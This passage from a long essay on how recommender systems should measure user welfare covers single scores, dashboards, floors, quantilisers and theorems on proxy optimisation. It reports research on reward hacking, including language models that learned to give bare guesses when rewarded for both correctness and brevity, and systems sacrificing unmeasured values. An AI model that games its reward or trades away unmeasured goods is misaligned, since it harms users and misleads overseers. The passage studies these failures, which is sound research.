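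Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that could support such a score:

- whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value;
- whether users act for the reasons the designers assume;
- whether the parts of the model relate to each other as expected;
- whether the score agrees with outside measures, such as surveys;
- whether using it has good consequences, or leads more people to complain or quit.

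They concentrate on how the parts relate. The anchored score is testable, but on their evidence it is not yet well tested.

### Choice, preference and welfare

Khosrowi and Beck think the problem is more basic than the choice of score. They think recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. One reason for doubt is that users choose only from what the system shows them, as Neidhardt (2026) points out in *Beyond Personalization*.

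Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how users' choices can fail to reflect their welfare even on a platform that wants only to make them happy. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because guests emptied it, although some of them had hoped the host would take it away. Their model divides the user into impulsive and reflective selves, and defines welfare by the reflective self's preferences alone.

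After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. While the reflective self is interested, items are worth *v* on average, and every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

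items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temptation | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some temptation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong temptation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As much as the user will bear | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| More lasting interest, no temptation | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

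If the company can change only the level of temptation, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. Any further increase makes the user stop visiting, so engagement climbs steadily as temptation rises and then collapses. The company can't use session length to distinguish the last two feeds in the table, even though one is worthless to the user and the other is the best of the five.

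Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very tempting and all content has roughly equal value. They suggest ways for a platform to check whether it meets those conditions. It can survey users to see whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. It can look for longer sessions combined with fewer visits, because users decide reflectively whether to come back. It can also ask people how long they want to spend on the platform and compare that with how long they do. Minimising that gap would be a poor objective, since someone who never visits has no unwanted use.

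Supporters of a single score can accept all of this, because it shows that session length is a badly tested score and suggests how to test it. Their answer to Khosrowi and Beck depends on which score they propose. Life satisfaction surveys ask people to judge their lives directly, so they need no inference from choice to welfare. Equivalent income is defined with explicit rules for which preferences count. Their answer is weakest for the anchored model, because a user who is hooked on something may never press "See less often". In the final version of the Twitter model, lingering on a tweet for more than 12 seconds indicates value with a probability of 0.948, slightly higher than for a reply, but people also linger on things that merely tempt them.

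Much of this criticism applies equally to multidimensional measures. Temptation can raise watch time, replies and shares together, so an index needs at least one measure from outside the session. Sen's approach offers a theory of welfare, which answers part of Khosrowi and Beck's complaint. But a platform that infers functionings from clicks still has to justify the inference. Small effects are also a problem for an index, because detecting them requires a large sample for each survey-based dimension.

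Two objections apply mainly to single scores. Sen's argument about adaptive preferences counts especially against life satisfaction. A score based on each user's own life can miss harm to others, such as harm from a false rumour that leaves its readers content. *The Green Book 2026* tells British government officials to use summary figures for an initial ranking of options, but warns that one such figure "is not enough to make a balanced judgement".

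## The case for keeping the measures separate

Other writers would watch several dimensions of welfare, or protect each of them, without merging them into a single quantity to maximise. In 2009, a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi for the French government argued for measuring social progress with a dashboard, a set of indicators read side by side. The commission pointed out that a gauge that added a car's speed to its remaining fuel would not help the driver.

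The chairs of a follow-up group wrote in the OECD's *Twelve recommendations on the way ahead in measuring well-being* that no single metric would ever be a good measure of a country's health, even of its economic health alone. They also suggested that governments might have responded differently to the Great Recession if they had used a dashboard, which is plausible but hard to check. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, but it also recommended developing a few headline indicators because a detailed dashboard doesn't always suit public communication or high-level decisions. Even people who favour dashboards therefore feel some pressure to shorten them, and that pressure is much greater for a recommender, which must rank posts.

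### Ranking only where reasonable weights agree

A dashboard shows what has changed, but not which of two feeds is better overall. Sen proposes a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. His intersection method, which Brun and Tungodden (2004) examine, ranks one option above another only if it ranks higher under every relevant set of weights.

Suppose a company rates three feeds from 0 to 10 on two measures, one of which is information. Its advisers disagree about the weights, but all think information should count for 40% to 60% of the total.

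| Feed | Keeping users informed | Leaving them in control of their time | Total if information counts for 40% | Total if information counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each total changes linearly with the weight, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. Feeds A and B both score higher than C at each end, so both rank above it. A scores higher than B at one end and lower at the other, so that pair stays unranked.

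The intersection method settles more comparisons than simply checking whether one feed is at least as good as another on every measure. That check would rank none of these feeds, because each beats each of the others on one measure. With the intersection method, advisers who will never agree on exact weights can still agree to drop C.

They still have to agree on the range. If information could count for anything from 10% to 90%, the method would leave all three pairs unranked. If it had to count for at least 45%, A would rank above B. Choosing a range is easier than choosing one set of weights, but it is the same sort of value judgement, and a company could pick a range to get the answer it wanted.

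Brun and Tungodden also point out that an index that uses the same weights for everyone can record a gain for people who would all prefer what they had before. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says that a change everyone prefers is an improvement. Sen thought the conflict arose partly because such an index ignores people's own rankings, and he proposed the intersection method in response, but Brun and Tungodden show that this method doesn't resolve it.

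### Options on a par

Feeds A and B are not equal, because they fail the small improvement test that philosophers use to check for equality. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one should put it ahead. Raising A's control score from 4 to 4.5 improves A, but its total is still only 6.3 when information counts for 40%, so A still doesn't rank above B.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and making one of them slightly more creative wouldn't make him seem more creative than the other. Yet Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless painter, so the difference between music and painting doesn't make comparison impossible. On this view, someone choosing between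 options on a par still has reasons to pick either.

Some philosophers reply that one option really is better and we just don't know which. Whether they are right matters to a platform because further research could resolve ignorance but not parity. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) sides with those who think the difficulty lies in the values themselves, arguing that ethics experts could agree about everything, with complete certainty, and still accept several different weightings as permissible.

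Wang also argues that current AI agents can't recognise such choices. A weighted sum gives every option a number, so each option must be better than, worse than or equal to any other. Engineers sometimes use a Pareto front instead, which keeps every option that no other option beats or matches on all measures. But this keeps too many options, including feed C in the example. Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models with slightly different weights. The agent would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher, and would treat disagreement between the models as a sign of a hard choice. This resembles a software version of Sen's method, though Wang presents it as a concept and hasn't tested it.

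### Floors and shadow prices

A ranker can keep measures separate by maximising one and setting a floor, or minimum level, for each of the others. Floors fit Nussbaum's view that more of one capability can't make up for a shortfall in another. Poverty measures use similar cut-offs.

Suppose a feed has five places and must include at least two news stories. Within that rule, the software picks the posts it predicts the user will enjoy most. The top five entertainment posts have predicted enjoyment scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 every day, but the scores for news stories vary.

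| Day | Enjoyment of the best three news stories | Stories shown without a floor | Enjoyment lost because of the floor | Smallest bonus per story that gives the same feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ordinary | 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Big story | 9.5, 8.5, 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On the quiet day, the floor replaces posts worth 6 and 5 with stories worth 3 and 2. An engineer could produce the same feed without a floor by adding a bonus of just over 4 points to every news story and sorting by the total. The bonus has to lift the second story, worth 2, above the post worth 6.

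Any floor that affects the result works in much the same way. Let *v* be the enjoyment a post provides and *c* its contribution to the protected dimension. Let *λ* be the enjoyment lost when the floor rises by one small unit. Now take the best feed that just meets the floor, and imagine a change that adds enjoyment but gives up one unit of *c*. If it added more than *λ*, the software could make the change, restore the lost unit elsewhere at a cost of *λ*, and end up with more enjoyment while still meeting the floor. The feed would not have been the best after all. So no such change can add more than *λ*, and the best feed is also the one that maximises the total of

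score = v + λc

Economists call *λ* the shadow price of the floor. It is zero when the feed exceeds the floor. The feed also needs no bonus on the day of the big story, because it would include exactly two news stories anyway. With several floors, the score becomes *v* + *λ*₁*c*₁ + *λ*₂*c*₂ and so on, which has the same form as an engagement formula. The argument assumes that the software can adjust the feed in small steps and that each further unit of *c* reduces *v* by at least as much as the last. When the software can only add or remove whole posts, a range of bonuses may give the same feed, and with several floors the match may be only approximate.

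Trade-offs therefore return, but they now change with circumstances. A fixed bonus of 2.5 would put one story in the quiet day's feed and two in each of the others. The number of stories varies because the bonus fixes how much enjoyment the feed will give up for each one, whereas a floor does the reverse. A floor makes sense if a particular minimum matters, such as the amount of local news someone needs to follow council decisions. Otherwise, the company may be giving up a lot of enjoyment to meet an arbitrary number.

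Floors also leave some choices open. The software gets no credit for exceeding a floor, so it will tend to settle at the minimum. Floors can also conflict. A five-place feed can't hold two news stories, two posts from friends and two lessons, so someone has to make a trade-off by choosing which floor to lower. A manager who learns that a floor lowers enjoyment by 4 points per story and leaves it in place has also accepted that trade-off, at least for the day.

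### Limits on the optimiser

Floors protect only what somebody measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a broader restriction, under which a system may not change anything its objective leaves out. In their example, a recommender's designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

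Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero. With starting values chosen for illustration, the results are:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Maximise the first two freely | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Maximise them with the others fixed | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
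| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 explains why the restriction helps. Suppose the objective assigns the correct value to the attributes it includes, given the current levels of all the others. As long as those levels stay fixed, the objective equals the true value, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. The proof takes one line because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The designers must still know the right trade-off rates among the attributes they include.

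Holding the other attributes constant is the harder requirement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, adds that designers often leave attributes out because they can't measure them, and so may have no way to keep them constant. A company could limit how far a new feed departs from the old one and hope that community wellbeing stays much the same, but this would also preserve any problems the old feed already had.

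The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2016 as a way to restrict how hard a system searches for high scores. A recommender using one would generate many feeds with an ordinary method, such as a simple ranking method with a good record, then score them and show one at random from the top tenth. No feed could then be more than ten times as likely to appear as it was under the ordinary method. If one ordinary feed in 10,000 does some harm that the score misses, at most one in 1,000 of the new feeds will do it. A system that always picked the feed with the top score might choose a harmful one every time.

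This guarantee holds even if nobody has identified the harm in advance, which is an advantage over floors. But the limit is only as good as the ordinary feeds it starts from, and it is weaker for harms that build up over time. If a harm requires a particular sequence of three feeds, choosing each feed separately could make that sequence up to a thousand times as likely.

Neth's preferred advice is for designers to build the best proxy they can, optimise it until true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, not its exact level.

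Separate measures are useful because a measure outside the objective can warn that the objective no longer tracks welfare. The Bank of England's experience offers some support, since M1, which was not its main guide, stayed reliable after £M3 had failed. But a separate measure can also lose its value as a warning if staff learn that a bad reading will cancel their launch.

Neth doubts the advice to stop optimising early for several reasons. True value may fall as soon as optimisation begins, it may be hard to tell whether it is rising or falling, and the damage may arrive late, as it did with Facebook's extra notifications. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the worst case, in which a system may destroy a great deal of something its score leaves out for a tiny gain in that score. They prove that the only safe policy is then to switch the system off immediately, which gains nothing. Stopping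 early can help only if the system does its damage slowly enough for people to notice and react.

Neth also worries that a fall in wellbeing might be due to a natural disaster or a hostile group rather than the optimiser. Platforms can deal with this better than governments can, by keeping a random group of users on the old ranking and comparing them with users on the new one. The comparison would miss harms that reach both groups, such as a false rumour that spreads from one to the other.

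### Breaking ties

The main objection to keeping the measures separate is that the company must still choose a feed to run, even if feeds A and B are unranked. A critic can say that this choice implicitly weights the measures. Running B, for example, seems to give information less than about 44% of the total weight.

Wang lists three ways for an AI agent to deal with a hard choice. It can pass the choice to a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang says no known technology lets agents revise their objectives as people do, and warns that agents able to do so might drift from human goals. Random choice suits minor matters, such as which of two good videos comes first, but seems wrong when a lot is at stake. Passing choices to people, which Chang favours, is too slow for individual posts.

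Having people weigh separate measures is too slow for ranking posts, but not for choosing between ranking formulas. Wang describes a similar division of labour in research on liver transplants. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances for each. Every rule put patients in a definite order, so no doctor would have to weigh fairness against survival each time a liver arrived. The researchers discarded rules that did worse than another on every count and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A platform could likewise let software rank posts with one formula while people used separate measures to choose that formula. The need to rank posts quickly therefore doesn't show that the company must adopt permanent weights for welfare.

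People who choose afresh each time can still make bad choices. With information weighted at 40% to 60%, the intersection method would have rejected the spring launch described earlier, which gave up three points of control for one of information. But it would not prevent every such loss. Suppose the company moves from A to B, which the method allows because neither ranks above the other. A year later, it moves from B to a version of A that scores 8.5 for information instead of 9. The method allows this too, because that pair is also unranked, and the company ends up with a worse feed than it started with under every weighting.

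The company could avoid this by changing its ranking only when every reasonable weighting favours the change. But that rule would protect whatever ranking it already had, which on most platforms is some form of engagement ranking. Under a less restrictive rule, the company would never adopt a feed that ranks below one it has already given up. This would allow the move from A to B and block the move to the weaker version of A. The company would have to keep a record of its past feeds and use the same measures and range of weights for each launch.

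## Does covering more dimensions prevent proxy failure?

The argument for covering more dimensions in a capability index is based on the claim that a system will sacrifice whatever its score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this claim, and their recommender example can be used to calculate how much each added dimension helps. But the same calculation shows that an index that includes everything can still do worse than a shorter one if its weights are wrong.

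### What happens to an omitted dimension

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until it can't raise the proxy further.

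In the recommender example described earlier, true value is the sum of four attributes whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes ad revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community wellbeing, partly for practical reasons. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

By Theorem 1, if the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. If community wellbeing were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the attention this frees to raise revenue, which would increase the proxy. The proxy would therefore not be at its maximum, and the state would not be final.

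True value can rise before it falls. The table uses the same starting feed as before and the same minimum of zero for every attribute. It shows one possible path, in which the system reduces the two omitted attributes by equal amounts.

| Step | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
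| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first step helps because the starting feed leaves some attention unused and has no engagement quality. The second step's gains still outweigh its losses. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true value falls, and the last step trades 2 points of diversity and wellbeing for a 0.14 rise in the proxy. A designer who watched only the proxy would see improvement at every step.

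Adding attributes to the index raises the final true value, but by less each time. If the proxy gives equal weight to *k* of the four attributes and ignores the rest, each of the *k* attributes ends at 10/√*k*, so true value ends at 10√*k*. True value is therefore 10 with one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. The second attribute adds 4.1 points, the third 3.2 and the fourth 2.7. Neth calls the gap between the best possible value and the value a proxy leads to the "ideal proxy loss", and notes that switching to the true objective is worthwhile only if the switch uses up less value than this gap. A company with a three-attribute index should therefore give up at most 2.7 units of value to measure the fourth.

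### When the damage has no limit

Theorem 1 doesn't prove that the final state is bad, since the omitted attributes might matter very little. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the damage can be as large as one likes. The main condition is that the states that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least some chosen amount form a compact set. Loosely, this means that anyone who keeps moving in one direction must eventually leave the set, by reaching a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worth too little.

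If such sets are compact for every chosen amount, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value down to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the sets are not all compact, this result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

The proof extends the reasoning behind Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among all possible states worth at least, for example, 5, one has the highest proxy score. The system can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute a little further and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy's maximum must therefore be among states worth less than 5. The same reasoning holds if 5 is replaced by 0 or by minus 1,000.

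Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their recommender meets these conditions, but its resource limit behaves as the theorem requires only while every attribute is at least zero. The limit squares each attribute, so lowering a wellbeing score from 0 to −3 would use up attention instead of freeing it, and the system would stop at zero. One of Neth's examples illustrates the theorem better. It has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, with a true value of *x* + *y* and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Neth sets the minimum for beauty at 0, and the other rows below extend the example.

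| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −3 | 4.31 | 1.31 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

In the last row, the system has given up ten extra points of beauty for less than a tenth of a point of happiness.

One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that the theorem covers only what would happen if the minimum were low enough, and it may not be. With a minimum of 0, true value ends at 4.25. That is worse for someone who starts with 3 of each attribute, worth 6 in total, but slightly better for someone who starts with 2 of each, worth 4, even though the proxy ignores beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

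The other objection is that compactness excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level. If nothing can be worth less than 0, every state that the resource limit allows is worth at least 0, including those with beauty at minus a million, so the set of these states is unbounded. But proxy failure doesn't depend on compactness. Neth rescales true value in the example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. Compactness then fails, yet the system ends in the same corner, which is still worse than the start with 3 of each. The objection matters for welfare measures because many have a fixed minimum, such as 0 on a life satisfaction scale.

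### When an incomplete index makes people worse off

Neth replaces compactness with two simpler conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best possible state, at least one attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's.

By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy never produces the best outcome if Minimal Balance holds, and eventually leaves people worse off than they are now if Actual Balance holds. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point because the best state has about 3.32 of each attribute. Actual Balance holds for the person who starts with 3 of each but not for the one who starts with 2, a difference that compactness did not capture.

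These conditions also show how complete an index needs to be. In the recommender example, a feed with any attribute at zero can be worth at most 17.3. If today's feed is worth 19, Actual Balance holds whichever attribute the index omits, so every incomplete index will eventually do harm. If today's feed is worth 16, as in the table above, an equally weighted three-attribute index would raise true value to 17.3, while the two-attribute index lowers it to 14.1. The two-attribute index does harm even though Actual Balance doesn't hold (a feed with no diversity could still be worth more than 16), so the condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary.

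A platform with a poor feed can thus gain from a fairly short index, but a platform whose feed is already well balanced has more to lose from whatever the index omits. Neth acknowledges that both conditions concern the long run. They don't establish how soon the losses would begin.

An index can also omit a dimension that it lists, if it measures only something correlated with that dimension. Theorem 1 still applies in that case, because its proof requires only that the proxy rises with the things it measures. For example, an index that measures "following public events" by the number of news stories a user opens omits the user's understanding of those events. The system will sacrifice that understanding wherever users open sensational stories more often than informative ones.

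### The right dimensions at the wrong rates

Neth uses the term "subset proxy" for a proxy that omits at least one attribute that matters. An index that includes them all can still be a trade-off proxy, which may exchange them at the wrong rates. In the recommender example, a weighted sum with positive weights leads to attributes in proportion to those weights, so that

true value = 10 × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) / √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

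The correct weights are equal, because true value is a plain sum.

| Attributes in the index | Weights | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 10 |
| Two | 1, 1 | 14.1 |
| Three | 1, 1, 1 | 17.3 |
| Four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 |
| Four | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 17.9 |
| Four | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 17.3 |
| Four | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 12.8 |

Moderate errors in the weights do fairly little harm. An index of all four attributes that gives two of them three times too much weight still does better than a perfectly weighted index of three. But once one weight is about 6.5 times too large, the complete index does worse than an equally weighted index of two. With weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, for example, the favoured attribute ends at 9.9 and each of the others at about 1, so the index behaves almost like a single metric.

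Errors approaching that size are plausible. Twitter's formula counted a reply as 54 likes in 2023 and as ten by 2026, a 5.4-fold change in the company's own trade-off rate. An error that large on one attribute would reduce true value in the example from 20 to 14.8.

Adding a dimension can still improve a badly weighted index. Three attributes with weights of 10, 1 and 1 give 11.9, and adding the fourth with a weight of 1 raises this to 12.8. If the first three weights are correct, adding the fourth attribute helps at any weight up to three times theirs. The limit falls to 2.25 times when a tenth, equally important attribute is added to nine correctly weighted ones. In this example, a small weight is always better than none, but too large a weight can be worse than leaving the attribute out. Designers who are unsure how much a new dimension matters should therefore start with a low weight.

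*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that an index that trades attributes off at the wrong rates can lead to any point on the Pareto frontier, where raising any attribute means lowering another, however low that point's true value. For every such point, some continuous index rises with every attribute and has its single highest score at exactly that point. A system that optimises this index hard enough will end up there, whatever method it uses. The proof constructs a surface that touches the set of possible states only at the chosen point, then builds an index whose highest attainable score lies on that surface.

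Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. Even so, some objectives that rise with both are highest when the system sacrifices satisfaction completely and serves as many cheap meals as it can.

In the recommender example, the worst points on the frontier are the corners, where one attribute is 10 and the others are 0. Each is worth 10, the same as maximising one attribute alone. A fairly simple index can lead to a corner. Suppose a company adds up the squares of the four attributes, counting revenue's square twice. Because the squares can total at most 100, the index can't exceed 100 plus the square of revenue, so it is highest when revenue is 10 and everything else is 0. Formulas that favour balance are less sensitive to wrong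 weights than this one, which favours extremes.

A complete index at least guarantees that the system ends up on the frontier and doesn't waste resources. In the example, the final value therefore can't fall below 10. True value can fall to its minimum across all possible states only if the set of those states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues call possible but not very natural.

Even the guarantee of reaching the frontier depends on accurate measures. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), which deals with combining imperfect reward signals, proves that an index that rises with every measure always chooses an option on the frontier of those measures. It also gives an example in which the truly best option is not on that frontier, because another option scores higher on every measure. Suppose a platform counts the news stories and friends' posts a user reads, as two separate measures.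 The best feed for someone who wants to get to bed might score lower than another feed on both. No positive weights would select it, because neither measure records what makes it better.

### How likely bad trade-off rates are

Cross and colleagues emphasise that they prove only that harmful trade-off proxies exist, and don't estimate how often designers or training would produce one. An estimate would require assumptions about which objectives are more likely than others. One natural assumption is that simpler objectives are more likely, but a follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, explains that a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to write it. Someone can always design a language in which a harmful objective has the shortest program, making harm as likely as they please, or one that makes harm as unlikely as they please. Evidence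 about the objectives that real training processes produce would be more useful.

Some evidence of this kind comes from language models. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Li, Woo and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The two rewards are compatible because short correct answers exist. The researchers then measured the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

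| Training reward | Solved by the smaller model | Solved by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14% | 8% |
| Correctness only | 48% | 63% |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 14% | 22% |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 20% | 21% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 45% | 58% |

With equal weights, both models learned to give bare guesses of about nine tokens. Adding a second desirable quality to the objective removed most of the benefit of training on the first. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where models rewarded for correctness and speed wrote fast programs that didn't work.

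Cutting brevity's weight to 10% made little difference, partly because the training method compares several answers to the same problem and rescales the differences between their rewards. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and rescaling brings that difference up to full size however small brevity's weight is. Training therefore did not apply the trade-off rates set by the formula's weights. In another experiment, with a flawed grader that also rewarded negative numbers as answers, the same 90-to-10 weighting preserved the larger model's accuracy but not the smaller one's.

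A recommender that adds up predicted probabilities at fixed weights doesn't rescale them in this way, so this particular failure may not carry over. The other part of the explanation is more general. Training favoured brevity because it was much easier to achieve than correctness. Within a day, a feed can show a user more of their friends' posts, but improving what the user knows about politics may take months. If an index rewards both, most of its early gains will probably come from the friends' posts.

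Li and colleagues' remedy, in the last row of the table, kept most of the accuracy and made the larger model's answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did. But it requires one reward to take priority over the others. A capability index usually has several equally important goals, a case Li and colleagues leave to future work.

### How much an objective must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach completeness through information. They ask how much an objective must contain about people's preferences before a very capable system can maximise it safely. They compare two baselines. A system that acts with no knowledge is mostly useless and harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A highly capable system that maximises an arbitrary goal is much more dangerous. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic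 if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the objective must satisfy

bits of information about preferences ≥ D / a

Here *a* is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. *D* grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. If *V* is the threshold and *ε* is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal,

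D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

With *V* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. It needs far more than *D* because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so it must identify many safe alternatives.

By comparison, ten two-digit weights contain at most about 66 bits. The measures in an index add more, since survey answers also carry information about what people want. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so on these invented figures a platform would need at least 4 million answers, which a large platform could collect. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far greater. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

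The bound depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes into clusters of equal value, and argue that the information requirement can remain just as large. But they still treat the clusters as unrelated. A capability index instead assumes that a few dimensions explain most of what makes outcomes good or bad. If that is right, an objective could be safe with far less information.

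They also prove that an objective with very little information can improve on the no-knowledge baseline if the optimisation is weak enough. A ranker that chooses among a few hundred candidate posts optimises much less strongly than the systems they have in mind, so the bound is better evidence against relying on a short list of dimensions under extreme optimisation than against using one to rank a feed today.

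### Whether to add a dimension or improve the weights

Adding a dimension to the index is worthwhile when a company can measure it well and has a rough idea of its importance. An incomplete index always gives the system an incentive to sacrifice the missing dimension for nothing, and including the dimension removes that incentive. But coverage doesn't determine which point on the frontier the system will reach, and we can't tell from the theorems whether the weights that companies actually choose lead to good points or bad ones.

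A platform could run an experiment to find out how much the exact weights matter. It would choose several sets of weights that informed people consider reasonable, use each set to rank the feed for a random group of users, and compare how the groups fare on every dimension. If the results are similar, the exact weights matter little and the platform should look for missing dimensions. If the results differ widely, better weights or a different formula would probably help more than another measure. The platform would also need to track some outcome that none of the indices includes, since a dimension missing from all of them could decline in every group. The experiment would have to last long enough for each version to make substantial changes, because in the recommender example even the two-attribute proxy raised true value at first.

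## How dimensions are combined into one index

Even when an index covers every dimension, its designers must still decide how much a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another. This trade-off rate depends on the scale of each measure, the weights, and the aggregation rule, which is the formula that combines the scores into one. Changing any of these can reverse the ranking of two feeds even if the measurements stay the same.

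### Scales and trade-off rates

Measures come in different units, so designers first normalise them, usually by converting each one to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum chosen for each measure affect the trade-off rate just as weights do. Suppose a company gives equal weight to two measures of its feed: the percentage of users who can answer a question about current events, and the minutes a day they spend on the feed against their own wishes. It scores unwanted use from 0 for 120 minutes to 1 for none. If it scores knowledge over the full range from 0% to 100%, a percentage point adds 0.01, as much as cutting unwanted use by 1.2 minutes. If it decides that no feed will ever fall below 30% or rise above 80% and uses that range instead, a percentage point adds 0.02, as much as cutting unwanted use by 2.4 minutes.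 The same gain in knowledge then offsets twice as much unwanted use, even though the weights are still equal.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known index in Sen's tradition is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income into one number for each country. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* still uses it as the headline measure and reports that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020.

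The table applies the minimum and maximum values in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) to two invented countries. Expected schooling is the number of years a child starting school can expect to complete, and mean schooling is the average number adults have completed. The education score is the average of the two. The index uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar expands people's capabilities less when their income is already high. An income of $5,300 therefore scores ln(5,300/100) ÷ ln(75,000/100), or 0.60.

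| | Minimum and maximum | Balanced country | Unbalanced country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 to 85 | 59 | 78.5 |
| Expected schooling (years) | 0 to 18 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Mean schooling (years) | 0 to 15 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Income per person | $100 to $75,000 | $5,300 | $5,300 |
| Health score | | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Education score | | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Income score | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HDI by arithmetic mean | | 0.600 | 0.600 |
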